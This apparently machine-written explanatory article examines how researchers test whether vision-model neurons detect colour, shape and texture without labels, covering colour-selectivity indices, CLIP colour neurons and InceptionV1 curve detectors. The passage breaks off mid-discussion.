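# Do the learned features of vision models correspond to colour, shape and texture, and how can this be checked without labels?

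## The question, and what ImageNet's labels leave out

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns the name of a category, such as "zebra" or "fire engine". Most classifiers in use are neural networks, which are long series of multiplications and additions. Their numerical settings, called weights, come from training on labelled photographs rather than from a programmer. Between the pixels and the category names, the network computes hundreds of thousands of intermediate numbers. Researchers who study these numbers often report that one of them "detects" something a person would recognise, such as red, a curve, a grid or fur.

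Red, curves, grids and fur are primitives, which are simple visual properties that many object categories share. The usual evidence that a model's feature corresponds to a primitive is a row of photographs for which the feature's value is high. This evidence is hard to grade because ImageNet, the collection of photographs on which many vision models train, labels each picture by the object in it and has no label for "red" or "curved". This matters in practice because developers and outside auditors use such descriptions of features to find out what a model has learned.

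### From pixels to features

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, and each pixel holds three numbers, for the strength of red, green and blue. A convolutional network slides a small window across this grid. At each position, it multiplies the numbers inside the window by a fixed set of weights, adds up the products and, in most designs, replaces a negative total with zero. The result is called an activation. One set of weights, applied at every position, makes one unit (often called a "channel" or "neuron"), and the units that share the same input make a layer. Suppose a unit has positive weights for red and negative weights of the same total size for green and blue. Its activation is high where the picture is red and zero over a white wall, where the three colours cancel.

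The next layer does the same with the activations of the layer before it, so each of its units draws indirectly on a larger piece of the photograph, called the unit's receptive field. Receptive fields grow quickly in AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012. *On the Relationship between Visual Attributes and Convolutional Networks* (Escorcia, Niebles and Ghanem, 2015) describes the network's design: a first layer of 96 units with a window 11 pixels wide, four more convolutional layers, and three final layers in which every unit draws on the whole picture. The window sizes and steps it lists imply that the five convolutional layers have receptive fields 11, 51, 99, 131 and 163 pixels wide, in a picture 227 pixels wide. A unit in the first layer can therefore respond to nothing larger than an edge or a spot of colour. *Shape or Texture* (2021) summarises earlier studies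 which also found that early layers respond to patterns such as edges and blobs, and deeper layers to more complex ones.

A vision transformer first cuts the photograph into squares, typically 16 pixels on a side, which gives 196 squares for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels. It then turns each square into a list of several hundred numbers, called a patch token. In every layer, an operation called attention updates each token with a weighted mixture of all the tokens, using weights computed from the tokens themselves. The token for the top left corner can therefore hold information about the bottom right corner after a single layer. This makes the receptive field the whole picture almost from the start, whereas a high activation at one position in a convolutional network must have its cause within a known window.

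A feature is any quantity inside the network that somebody proposes as meaningful. It may be the activation of one unit or a weighted sum over many units, *f* = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ, where the *a*'s are the activations of a layer and the *w*'s are fixed. Researchers call such a sum a direction because the *w*'s define an arrow in the space of possible activations.

### Colour, shape and texture

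We can define colour, shape and texture by the changes to a picture that preserve them. Shuffling the pixels preserves colour. Repainting an object preserves its shape, which is the course of its outline or contours. Texture is a pattern that repeats across a surface, and cutting up the surface and rearranging the pieces preserves it if each piece is larger than the repeating element.

In *Contributions of Shape, Texture, and Color in Visual Recognition* (2022), Ge, Xiao and colleagues turned definitions much like these into image operations. For shape, they kept the object's silhouette and an estimate of its depth. For texture, they removed the colour and pasted together four square patches from inside the object. For colour, they broke the image down into waves and shifted the waves at random, which destroys outlines. The separation is imperfect because shifting a wave doesn't change its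 strength, so regular stripes still leave a trace in the "colour" image.

Shape and texture cannot be cleanly separated, as a zebra's stripes show. A window 11 pixels wide may contain a single border between black and white, which is a contour and therefore shape. A window of 51 pixels may contain several parallel stripes, whose borders together form a texture. At 163 pixels the outline of the leg or back is visible, which is shape again at a larger scale. The neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte said in Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures*, an article on the finding that classifiers often rely on texture where people rely on shape, "You can think of texture as shape at a fine scale." A unit that responds to a zebra's flank may therefore be detecting edges or stripes, and the photograph of the zebra is not enough to tell which.

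Accuracy measurements also show this overlap. Ge and colleagues picked twelve ImageNet categories that shape seemed to define. A network given only the shape images of these categories reached 90% accuracy, and one given only the texture patches reached 84%. Perhaps the patches contained small pieces of contour, or perhaps certain surfaces occur with certain outlines. Either way, high accuracy on a category is poor evidence of which property a network has used.

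### What "this feature detects red" can mean

The sentence can make three claims, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

The weakest claim is that the feature responds to red, meaning that its average activation is higher where the picture is red than where it is not. A stronger claim is that the feature is selective, meaning that it responds to little else. A feature can respond reliably to red and still be far from selective. Suppose a unit is active on 90% of red image patches and 10% of all others, and that 2% of patches are red. Out of every 1,000 patches, the unit is then active on 18 red ones and 98 that are not red, so about 84% of the patches that activate it are not red.

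The third claim is that the network's decisions depend on the feature. A unit may respond only to red without affecting the predicted category, because later layers give it little weight or because other units carry the same information. Testing for dependence requires an intervention, such as setting the unit to zero and counting the resulting errors. A related experiment removes the property from the photograph instead, for example by turning it grey, and measures how far accuracy falls. This shows how much the model as a whole relies on colour, but not which unit carried the colour.

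### Why units and features do not match one to one

Training adjusts the weights so that the network outputs the right category. It does not require individual units to match concepts people have words for, and two kinds of mismatch are common. A unit may be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things, such as cat faces and car bonnets. A feature may also exist only as a direction in activation space, spread across many units.

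The superposition hypothesis accounts for both. On this view, a network holds more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. The pressure to do so comes from a shortage of units. InceptionV1, a classic vision model, has around 10,000 neurons according to the online journal Distill, and a million photographs surely contain more things worth telling apart than that.

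Two units can represent three features without error if only one feature is present at a time. Suppose, for simplicity, that the units can also take negative values, and that features A, B and C have the directions (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2), which are 120 degrees apart. When only A is present, the units hold (1, 0). To measure each feature, the next layer multiplies the two units' values by the matching numbers in that feature's direction and adds the results. This gives 1 for A and −½ for both B and C. The layer replaces negative totals with zero, so only A remains. When A and B are present together, the units hold (½, √3/2) and the totals are ½, ½ and −1, so A and B are each recovered at half strength. The scheme therefore works well only for features that seldom occur together.

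In this example, the first unit's value changes with all three features, so anyone who studied that unit alone would find it polysemantic. B and C each need both units. Testing units one at a time can therefore miss a feature that the network computes.

### What the labels contain

To score a claim about red directly, we would need many pictures labelled with where red is present and where it is absent. Most research uses labels that name objects instead. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes 1,281,167 training photographs, 50,000 validation photographs and 100,000 test photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 object categories. About 40% of the training photographs also have boxes around the labelled object. The organisers also asked people to rate the categories on some general properties, but a rating for a whole category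 cannot show which of its photographs have the property.

ImageNet's categories come from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns by meaning. It groups animals by descent and manufactured things by purpose, so a zebra is close to a horse and far from striped cloth. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the validation photographs and found that about 12% of the original object labels were wrong and that a third of the photographs had more than one valid category. They also added new attributes, including reflections and toy or drawn versions of an object, but none for colour, shape or texture.

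It is common to say that ImageNet has no labels for primitives at all. This is nearly right, but two exceptions deserve a description.

Russakovsky and Fei-Fei (2010) collected attribute labels for 9,600 photographs, 25 from each of 384 categories in the full ImageNet collection, for *Attribute Learning in Large-Scale Datasets*. ImageNet's *Download the Object Attributes* lists the 25 attributes: eleven colours, two patterns (spotted and striped), four shapes (long, round, rectangular and square) and eight textures, from furry to wet. Paid online workers saw each photograph cropped to the object and answered yes or no to whether the object had a given attribute. According to ImageNet's notes on the labels (2010), an object counted as "red" if at least a quarter of it was red, while for "round" workers judged the whole object.

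Three workers answered each question, and Russakovsky and Fei-Fei counted only unanimous answers. They dropped five attributes, including blue, because each had fewer than 75 positive examples. For the remaining 20, 4% of the labels were positive, 68% negative and 28% ambiguous. Furry had 1,274 positive photographs, red 262 and striped 99. Zebra did not qualify as a striped category because no more than half of its photographs got a unanimous yes. ImageNet later added a fourth worker's answers for the ambiguous cases, which cut their number by almost 60%. This reduces the noise but doesn't resolve the other difficulties.

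A label for a whole object doesn't record where in the image an attribute appears. It cannot confirm that a unit was active on the red part, and it counts against a good red detector that responds to a red curtain behind a white dog. The label "round" doesn't help test a claim about curves, since a square table can have curved legs. Attributes also correlate with object categories, and a study of AlexNet shows the consequences.

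Escorcia and colleagues used the 2010 labels to find, for each attribute, a weighted sum of AlexNet's activations that would predict it, under a limit that forced most weights to zero. For the 20 attributes of the original study, on photographs outside the training data, the sums ranked a photograph with the attribute above one without it about 89% of the time, compared with 81% for the hand-designed measurements of 2010. In a fit to the whole set, the sum for an average attribute used about 1.2% of the network's 660,000 activations, or some 8,000. The number of units involved may be much smaller, because each unit in the first layer supplies 3,025 of these activations, one for every position. The sums for attributes that often occur together, such as furry and brown, also used many of the same activations.

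Escorcia and colleagues then set the selected activations to zero. Accuracy fell further than when they silenced an equal number at random, in some cases by over 20 percentage points more. Silencing the activations selected for black, brown and furry reduced accuracy most for categories such as gazelle and Irish setter. This is consistent with the network using fur and colour to identify animals, but also with the selected activations detecting the animals themselves. After a correction for layer size, the largest share of these activations lay in the last layer, whose 1,000 outputs are the category scores, and a high score for "Irish setter" is good evidence that the animal is furry. Because the labels are so closely tied to categories, it is hard to tell whether an activation detects fur or dogs.

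The other exception, *ImageNet-X* (Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2022), is far larger. It annotates all 50,000 validation photographs and 12,000 training photographs for sixteen factors, including colour, shape, texture and pattern. A single trained annotator compared each photograph with three typical photographs of the same category and ticked the factors that made it different. A tick for colour, which 12,995 validation photographs received, means that the object differs in colour from the typical examples, but does not record which colour it is. A red fire engine gets no tick for colour if the typical fire engines are red, and an ordinary zebra gets none for pattern. Texture received only 878 ticks. Annotators also wrote a short description of each photograph, and "red" and "blue" are among the most common one-word summaries. They used such a word only where it named the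 main difference, so a photograph described without the word "red" may still contain red.

The two sets were made to link categories by appearance and to explain a classifier's mistakes. A set made for scoring features would have to label the primitives in each region, which would take considerable work. For *Learning Deep Representation with Large-scale Attributes*, Ouyang, Li and colleagues (2015) needed about 5,000 hours to label some 180,000 ImageNet objects. The labels were mostly for viewpoint, parts and occlusion, and none described colour or texture in general.

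Researchers have used several substitutes for the missing labels. They compute the property from the pixels. *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (2026), for example, groups photographs by high, medium and low values of three low-level measurements. They also draw pictures with a program, which lets them set the colour, angle or spacing exactly. They borrow labels from other datasets whose annotators marked textures and materials, as *Network Dissection* (2017) does. Or they ask people what the pictures that activate a feature have in common.

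## Colour: neurons that respond less when the image turns grey

Colour is easier to test without labels than shape or texture, because a program can remove it from a photograph and leave most outlines and surface patterns in place. Researchers measure a single neuron's colour selectivity mainly by looking at the colours in the images that activate it most, or by turning those images grey and seeing how far the activation falls. The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same neuron.

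### Measuring the colour of an average image

Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, studied VGG-M, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. Its five convolutional layers have 96, 256, 512, 512 and 512 neurons. For each neuron, they collected the image crops that activated it most, keeping at most 100 and only those that reached 70% of its highest activation. They then averaged the crops pixel by pixel and called the result the "neuron feature":

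NF = (1/*N*) × (*w*₁*I*₁ + *w*₂*I*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*I*ₙ)

Here *I*₁ to *I*ₙ are the *N* crops, and each weight *w* is the crop's activation divided by the neuron's highest activation. A pixel stays red in the average if it is red in every crop, but comes out greyish if it is red in some crops, green in others and blue in the rest. Similarly, outlines stay clear only if the crops share them, so some neurons in VGG-M have a blurred average.

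Rafegas and colleagues compute the colour selectivity index from this average image. They treat each pixel as a point in a space with three axes, one for brightness, which runs from black through grey to white, and two for colour. They then find the line along which the points spread most, giving more weight to pixels on which the crops agree, and measure the angle between this line and the brightness axis. The index is this angle divided by 90 degrees, so it lies between 0 and 1. It is 0 if the pixels differ only in brightness and 1 if they differ only in colour. A line that moves one step in colour for every step in brightness makes an angle of 45 degrees and scores 0.5.

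By this measure, about 40% of the neurons in the first layer are colour selective, 30% in the second and around 20% in the deeper layers. Because the deeper layers have more neurons, these percentages imply that the number of colour-selective neurons rises, from about 38 in the first layer to 77 in the second and roughly 100 in each of the others. Rafegas and colleagues don't state how high the index must be for a neuron to count as selective, so the shares are hard to compare with those of other studies.

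They also ran VGG-M on a subset of ImageNet in colour and in grey. Its first guess was wrong for 27.5% of the photographs in colour and 51.1% in grey, and its first five guesses were all wrong for 10.1% in colour and 26.4% in grey. Testing a whole network on grey images does not show which neurons carry the colour information.

### Turning the same crops grey

A later index applies the grey-image experiment to one neuron at a time. Zini, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2022), in *Planckian Jitter*, describe it and credit it to a 2018 paper by Rafegas and Vanrell. It again starts from the crops that activate a neuron most, but it compares the neuron's responses to those crops in colour and in grey:

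index = 1 − (sum of responses in grey) / (sum of responses in colour)

Both sets of responses are fractions of the neuron's highest activation. The index is 0 if the neuron responds as strongly to the grey crops as to the colour ones, and 1 if it stops responding to the grey crops. Zini and colleagues treat a neuron with an index above 0.25 as highly colour selective and one below 0.1 as practically colour-blind.

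The table works the index out for two invented neurons with identical responses in colour.

| Crop | Both neurons, in colour | Red detector, in grey | Strawberry detector, in grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Sum | 4.20 | 1.10 | 3.90 |
| Index | | 1 − 1.10/4.20 = 0.74 | 1 − 3.90/4.20 = 0.07 |

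The strawberry detector shows why the two indices can disagree. Most photographs of strawberries contain red fruit and green leaves, so the neuron's average image is strongly coloured and its angle index may be high. But the neuron may depend on the outline and the pattern of seeds, and would then respond almost as strongly to a grey strawberry. The angle index describes the colours that accompany high activation, and in photographs colour is correlated with many other features.

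The angle index can also miss a neuron that depends on colour. Suppose a neuron responds to any vivid colour, and its crops include a red car, a blue parrot and a green apple. The crops average to a dull grey, so the index is low even though the neuron stops responding when the colour is removed. *A Long Skip Connection for Enhanced Color Selectivity in CNN Architectures* points out the underlying assumption that a neuron has the same colour properties as the average of its image patches.

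Zini and colleagues compared networks that ought to differ in colour selectivity, which provides a check on the grey-image index. In this main experiment, they trained networks without labels by rewarding similar outputs for two altered versions of the same photograph. The usual alterations include "colour jitter", which randomly changes hue, saturation, brightness and contrast, and random conversion to grey. Training with these alterations rewards ignoring colour. As expected, it produced far fewer colour-sensitive neurons in the last layer than training on images that varied only as they would under natural changes of lighting. Leaving out the random conversion to grey also raised the number of these neurons considerably.

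However, the number of colour-sensitive neurons is a poor predictor of accuracy. On flower photographs shrunk to 32 pixels across, classifiers built on networks trained with the usual jitter reached 30.0% accuracy, while those built on networks trained with the lighting changes reached 42.8%. At 224 pixels, the usual jitter did better, with 93.2% against 90.3%. Zini and colleagues suggest that shape and texture are informative enough in the larger pictures for colour to add little.

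### What a fall in response leaves open

The grey-image index needs no labels and involves a real intervention, but a neuron can score high without being colour selective. One possible cause is the conversion to grey, which can erase the edge between two colours. *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition* (Singh, Bay and Mirabile, 2020), which tests whole classifiers on grey and wrongly coloured photographs, computes the grey level as 0.29 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue. This formula turns both pure red and a green of about half strength into a grey of about 0.29. A red berry against leaves of that green would lose its outline, so a neuron that detects the outline, whatever its colours, would respond less to the grey picture and appear colour selective.

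The choice of crops also raises the index. These crops have the highest responses in a large collection, so almost any alteration is likely to lower the response. Slightly blurring or shifting the same crops would show how much of the drop in response has nothing to do with colour.

The index also doesn't identify which colour a neuron responds to. The neuron that responds to any vivid colour and a neuron that responds only to red can both score 0.74. Changing the hue would distinguish them, since the red neuron should respond weakly to a blue strawberry and the other should still respond strongly. The most complete version of this experiment measures a neuron's response to every hue.

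### Colour opponency

Harris, Mihai and Hare (2020), in *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning*, recorded each neuron's response to plain, computer-generated coloured images, varying the hue in one-degree steps around the colour circle at full saturation. They were looking for colour-opponent neurons, a type known from the primate visual system, where some cells become more active for red light and less active for green. They classed a neuron as opponent if some hue raised its response above its response to a black image and another hue lowered it below that baseline.

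This definition is stricter than an earlier one. Rafegas and Vanrell (2018) suggested that neurons were opponent if their top crops fell into two groups of roughly opposite hue, typically red and cyan, blue and yellow, or magenta and green. Harris and colleagues object that such a neuron may respond to both colours. For example, a neuron with a baseline of 0.2 that responds at 0.9 to red and 0.8 to cyan does little to distinguish them. If its response to cyan were 0.05 instead, it would be opponent, because cyan would push it below its baseline. Top-activating crops cannot reveal this second case because they leave out everything that lowers the response.

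Harris and colleagues trained small networks on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories, and varied the number of neurons in the second layer from 32 down to one. When that layer had only one neuron, that neuron was colour opponent in nearly every network, but most neurons in the next layer were not. A narrow layer seems to force the network to encode colour compactly, as a difference between colours. Neurons in untrained networks already responded most and least to hues at the extremes of the red, green and blue input channels, such as pure red or cyan, so a preference for one of these hues is weak evidence that a network has learned anything about colour.

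Rafegas and Vanrell (2017), in *Color Representation in CNNs*, also found opponent coding in the early stages of a network. In deeper layers, they found colour strongly entangled with shape, in neurons that respond to parts of objects or to objects in particular surroundings.

### Colour and form, separately or together

Because of this entanglement, high scores on both indices do not show that a neuron "detects red". Rafegas and colleagues describe a neuron in the fourth layer of VGG-M as selective for red mushrooms. Such a neuron could score highly on both indices, since its crops are red and it may stop responding when they turn grey, but it would not respond to a red car. Distinguishing it from a red detector would require varying the colour and the object independently.

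In *Joint representation of color and form in convolutional neural networks*, Taylor and Xu (2021) ran an experiment of this kind on whole layers. They coloured 50 objects in 12 colours of equal brightness and saturation and showed them to five networks, including AlexNet and ResNet-50. For each object and layer, they correlated the activation patterns for every pair of colours, giving 66 similarity scores, and then compared these scores between objects. The layer codes colour independently of form if the scores follow the same pattern for different objects, and codes the two jointly if the pattern changes with the object, for example if red and orange produce similar activations for a top hat but not for a necklace.

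In all five networks, the similarities agreed closely between objects in the early layers and much less in the later ones. Taylor and Xu found the same decline when they replaced the objects with plain silhouettes or with simple bars at 12 angles, so neither surface texture nor object category can fully explain it. Correlations in the training photographs, such as yellow bananas, do not seem to be the cause either, since a ResNet-50 trained on pictures repainted in the styles of random paintings showed an equal or slightly steeper decline. Networks with random weights showed only a small decline, which suggests that training for object recognition is the main source.

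Taylor and Xu found that the similarities changed less from object to object in the random networks than in the trained ones, even though the random networks had the weakest colour signal of all. So the changes in the later layers are not merely due to those layers holding less colour information, which would let small disturbances scramble the similarities.

The method describes whole layers, so it cannot identify which neurons combine colour with form. But it gives a reason to distrust a colour index measured on only one kind of object, especially in a deep layer.

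*Transformation Laws in Neural Representations* (2026) reports measurements on ResNet-50 that support the same conclusion. The activations trace a closed curve as the hue of an image goes once around the colour circle. Slow variation, with at most two cycles per turn, accounts for 93% of this movement in the first of the network's four main stages and 65% in the last. The paper also measures how well a readout of hue transfers from one shape to another, and reports 0.71 degrees at the second stage and 11.47 degrees at the third. If these are errors, as the unit implies, they suggest that hue becomes harder to read independently of shape.

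A network whose layers run in parallel streams can separate colour from other features, but trained copies of the same design don't always do so. *An analysis of information segregation in parallel streams* examines such a network. In one copy, the colour-selective filters of the first layer gathered in one stream and the colourless ones in the other. In a second copy, both streams contained colour-selective filters. Across copies, the larger the difference between streams in the first layer, the larger it tended to be in later layers, with correlations of 0.61 to 0.80.

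### Colour neurons in CLIP

OpenAI's CLIP learned to match images with text from 400 million pairs of images and captions. Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025), in *Color in Visual-Language Models*, applied the grey-image index to a version with a convolutional image encoder, using the 100 ImageNet patches that most activated each neuron. They found a somewhat smaller share of colour-selective neurons than in networks trained to recognise objects. They suggest that learning to read text turned some colour neurons into pattern neurons, but they did not compare the encoder before and after it learned to read.

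The hues that CLIP's colour neurons respond to closely match the distribution of hues in ImageNet, with a correlation of 0.965. Arias and colleagues take this match as a property of the model, but part of it may come from the method, because they measured the neurons' hues on average images made from ImageNet patches.

In their second experiment, Arias and colleagues avoid this difficulty by generating 495,000 images of colour words in coloured type on coloured backgrounds, such as the word "green" in blue type on yellow. Colours and words appear in almost every combination, so a neuron that responds to blue type cannot be scoring highly because of some object that is usually blue. Some neurons responded to a colour wherever it appeared, and others to one written colour word in any colour of type. A small group, which they call multimodal, responded to both a colour and its written name.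 They found these neurons in shallower layers than earlier studies had, which is surprising because a neuron needs a receptive field several letters wide to distinguish words.

CLIP's answers also show a gap in the two colour indices. Both define colour as a departure from grey, so neither can find a neuron that detects white. When Arias and colleagues asked CLIP for the colour of a black, white or grey shape on a coloured background, it named the background's colour in 99.8% of cases.

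### Vision transformers

Applying these tests to a vision transformer requires deciding what counts as a neuron. In a convolutional network, each channel is a natural choice. *IRIS* (2026), a study of how transformers respond to the angle of lines, explains that the list of numbers each patch token carries from layer to layer has no such natural units. The study therefore measures selectivity in three ways, one of which uses the neurons of the MLPs, the small networks inside each layer.

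In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) named neurons in four vision transformers, each with 12 layers and 768 MLP output neurons per layer. They used CLIP-Dissect, which finds the images that activate a neuron most and picks, from a list of 20,000 words, the one that CLIP matches best to those images. They kept only the neurons with above-average matches, a little over 300 per layer. Colour words were the largest group in the first layer of all four models, and in one model CLIP-Dissect named 19 neurons "green". The last layer had almost no colour words, and names of objects, animals and plants were the most common.

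This resembles the decline in VGG-M, but the evidence is weaker. Names based on the top images have the same defect as the angle index, since a neuron named "green" may be responding to the texture of grass. The method also gives each neuron only one name, so a late-layer neuron that depends on both redness and petals may be named "flower" and left out of the colour count, even though it would respond less to a grey flower. Turning the top images grey would show whether colour matters in both cases, but Dorszewski and colleagues did not do this.

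Other recent work measures colour across whole layers. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) scores how closely eleven image encoders match humans in how they arrange colours. In nine of them, the match weakens towards the output. The exceptions are two masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of a picture, a task for which colour is useful. *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?* (2026) extends the comparison to 50 encoders, both convolutional networks and transformers. Such scores can show that a layer retains colour, but it may do so without any single neuron that detects red.

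## Shape: testing curve detectors with drawn curves

Unlike colour, curves can't be removed from a photograph without changing the rest of the picture, so researchers tend to test claims about shape by drawing pictures that contain a known shape and almost nothing else. They then measure how strongly a neuron responds to these pictures. Neuroscientists have long used this method to study cells in animal brains.

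A team at OpenAI did an unusually detailed study of this kind on InceptionV1. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) explain in *Zoom In* that curves made a good test case partly because claims about curve detectors are neither widely accepted nor widely doubted. Hardly anyone doubts that image classifiers contain edge detectors, but many researchers are sceptical of reported detectors for ears, cars or faces. Curves are also easy to draw, and the neurons that detect them lie only a few layers from the pixels.

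### A survey of the first five layers

The team first sorted the 1,056 neurons in InceptionV1's first five layers into groups. For each neuron, they looked at the photographs that activate it and at its weights to neighbouring layers. They also made a feature visualization, a picture that a program makes by changing random noise step by step to maximize the neuron's activation.

Most neurons in the first layer respond either to a contrast between two colours or to an edge at one angle and position. The edge detectors nearly always come in pairs with opposite weights, so that one responds when a given side of the edge is dark and the other when that side is light. Neurons in the second layer combine these pairs, so they respond to edges at one angle but depend much less on the edge's exact position. In the third layer, about a quarter of the neurons respond to a longer line, and others to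 hatching, corners or very small curves. The fourth layer adds larger curves, small circles and triangles. It also contains "black and white" detectors, whose large weights from colour neurons are almost all negative, so they are active where colour is absent. The fifth layer has neurons for spirals, for fur that parts in a certain direction and for the boundaries between objects.

The team suspected that some of these families were real, but described many others as categories of convenience, and they had looked at some neurons for only a few minutes. A name can also describe the pictures that activate a neuron better than it describes the neuron's role in the network. For example, later layers often seem to use the triangle detectors simply as detectors of several edges at once.

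Labels borrowed from another dataset can also mislead. *Network Dissection* names neurons by matching them to such labels, and the team compared these names with their own groups. One neuron in the fifth layer matched "cat" best, but it appeared to the team to detect whiskers pointing left.

### A feature that nobody had thought to label

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen neurons in the fourth layer that fitted no category the team had expected. Each responds when one side of its receptive field contains fine detail and the other side is smooth or blurred. Many of the photographs that activate them most show a sharp object against an out-of-focus background, such as the feathers on a hummingbird's head or the mesh of a microphone. But the neurons also respond to watermark text and to brushed metal next to a shiny screen, so they don't only detect the edges of objects.

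None of the 25 attributes in ImageNet's labels is close to this property. Scoring neurons against a list of labels can only identify properties on that list. With drawn pictures, researchers can test a description they thought of after looking at the neuron.

The team drew pictures with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse pattern on the other. They varied the angle of the dividing line and the ratio between the two patterns' frequencies (how often light and dark alternate over a given distance). They then plotted each neuron's activation against these properties. Neuroscientists call a graph of a cell's response to one varying property a tuning curve. Each of the fifteen neurons responded over a limited range of angles, and together they covered the full circle.

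The weights support the same description. The third-layer neurons that contribute most to these detectors fall into two clusters, one for fine textures and one for coarse textures. If a detector has positive weights from the fine-texture cluster on its left side, it has negative weights from that cluster on its right side, and the coarse-texture cluster has the reverse arrangement. The team summarised each cluster as a weighted sum of neurons and tested both sums on drawn patterns, each with a single frequency. One sum rose for fine patterns and the other for coarse ones, and the angle of the pattern had little effect on either.

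The sum for fine textures also responds slightly to bright green and magenta. Drawings that vary only in frequency and angle can't reveal this. This is a general weakness of drawn stimuli, which test only the properties the researcher chose to vary.

Of the 20 neurons in the next layer with the largest weights from these detectors, eight take part in some form of boundary detection. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports similar neurons in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, always between 29% and 33% of the way through the network.

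### Four claims about a curve neuron

The curve detectors that the team studied most closely are ten neurons in the fifth layer, called 3b. Olah and colleagues describe them as responding to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different orientation. Some experiments took a lot of manual work, so for these the team concentrated on a single neuron, 3b:379.

The team split the idea that these neurons detect curves into four claims. Causality means that the curve itself activates the neuron, rather than something that tends to occur with curves. Generality means that the neuron responds to a wide variety of curves, whatever their colour, brightness or texture. Purity means that the neuron has no important second function. Family means that the curve neurons together cover all orientations. None of the four claims is about whether the network's decisions depend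 on the neuron.

Feature visualization gives some direct evidence that curves cause the curve neurons to fire, because it adds to an image only what raises a neuron's activation. For these neurons, it always produced curves. The team also made sets of visualizations with an added reward for differing from one another, which should reveal any second kind of stimulus that activates the neuron about as strongly. These also showed curves. However, a stimulus that activates the neuron only moderately might never appear in an image made for maximum activation.

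The team therefore sampled photographs across the neuron's whole range, including the negative totals that the network replaces with zero. The highest values came from crops with curves much like those in the feature visualization. Weakly positive values came from imperfect curves, such as ones that were too flat or slightly rotated. Values near zero came mostly from straight lines or pictures without arcs. The most negative values came from curves more than 45 degrees away from the neuron's preferred orientation, so these curves suppress the neuron.

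Many of the photographs with the highest activations are of clocks, so the neuron might detect clocks. To rule this out, the team examined which neurons in the previous layer had contributed to the activation. A neuron's total is a weighted sum of earlier activations, so each activation times its weight is the contribution of one earlier neuron at one position. (This is slightly simplified, because InceptionV1 also replaces negative values with zero at an intermediate step.) The team turned these contributions into pictures by running feature visualization on all the contributing neurons at once. For the photographs that activated 3b:379, the pictures traced curves, such as the rim of the clock.

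### Labelling 800 images without seeing the activations

The team then checked the neuron against human judgement. They sampled a fixed number of crops from each interval of activation, and one member sorted more than 800 of them by hand without seeing the activations. He used four groups: curves at about the right orientation, imperfect curves, curves more than 45 degrees off, and pictures unrelated to curves. The groups were clearly separated by activation, and almost all the strong activations came from crops he had labelled as curves.

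Strong activations are rare. The neuron is active in only 11% of cases, and the number of these cases falls exponentially as activation rises. This is partly what we would expect of a curve detector, because clear curves of one size and orientation are uncommon in photographs. But if we count every case equally, most of the neuron's activity is weak, and many of the weakly activating crops show no obvious curve. Most of the crops that do count as curves also activate the neuron weakly or not at all.

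The team did not report what share of all curves the neuron finds, because labelling errors would dominate the result. The neuron is inactive on about 8,900 of every 10,000 crops. If a person wrongly labelled 1% of these as curves, the neuron would appear to miss 89 curves that don't exist, which may be more than the number of clear curves in the sample.

Instead, the team weighted each case by its activation. The neuron's average activation is the sum of every possible activation multiplied by its probability, so we can measure the share that comes from curves. A crop with an activation of 400 counts as much as eight crops with an activation of 50. The following invented numbers show how the weighting changes the result.

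| Activation | Crops | Crops that show curves | Total activation | Activation from curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 200 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| 250 | 100 | 80 | 25,000 | 20,000 |
| 450 | 10 | 10 | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| All | 1,110 | 290 (26%) | 79,500 | 34,500 (43%) |

In this example, the top-activating crops all show curves but account for less than 6% of the total activation. Curves make up 26% of the active crops and 43% of the activation. For the real neuron, the team found that curves and imperfect curves together account for 55% of the average activation.

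Whether 55% is high depends on how common curves are. Suppose 5% of all crops showed a curve or imperfect curve at the right orientation. A neuron unrelated to curves would then get about 5% of its activation from those crops, so 55% would be eleven times the share expected by chance. The team doesn't calculate such a ratio, but they describe curves as a small fraction of the cases with weak or no activation. The result is therefore good evidence that the neuron responds to curves.

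It is much weaker evidence for purity, since the remaining 45% comes from crops that the labeller did not count as curves of the right orientation. The team attributes this to labelling errors and to noisy pictures that activate the neuron by mistake. Their main evidence is that the contribution pictures show faint curves in many of these crops, which the labeller may have missed. The labeller had also begun to see afterimages of curves after looking at so many. But the contribution pictures are not an independent check, because they show the patterns that the contributing neurons respond to. Many of those neurons detect smaller curves and lines, so the pictures are likely to contain curves whether or not a person would find one in the crop.

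Some choices in the method could also change the figure. One person, who had helped develop the hypothesis, did the labelling. Russakovsky and Fei-Fei, by contrast, had three workers answer each question about an ImageNet attribute, which showed how often people disagreed. The category of imperfect curves is also broad, since it includes arcs interrupted by an angle. On the other hand, weighting by activation may understate the neuron's selectivity, because some later operations keep only the largest activation in a neighbourhood, and the strong activations come from clear curves.

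The 55% figure also doesn't distinguish a curve detector from a detector of something similar. A neuron that responded to any edge at roughly the right angle would also get part of its activation from curves. To tell these apart, the team needed pictures in which they could change one property at a time.

### Drawing the curves

The team wrote a program that draws curves at any orientation and radius, and plotted the neurons' activations for each combination. Some drawings activated a neuron up to 24 standard deviations above its average over the dataset. The neurons responded most strongly to curves with about the same orientation and curvature as their feature visualizations.

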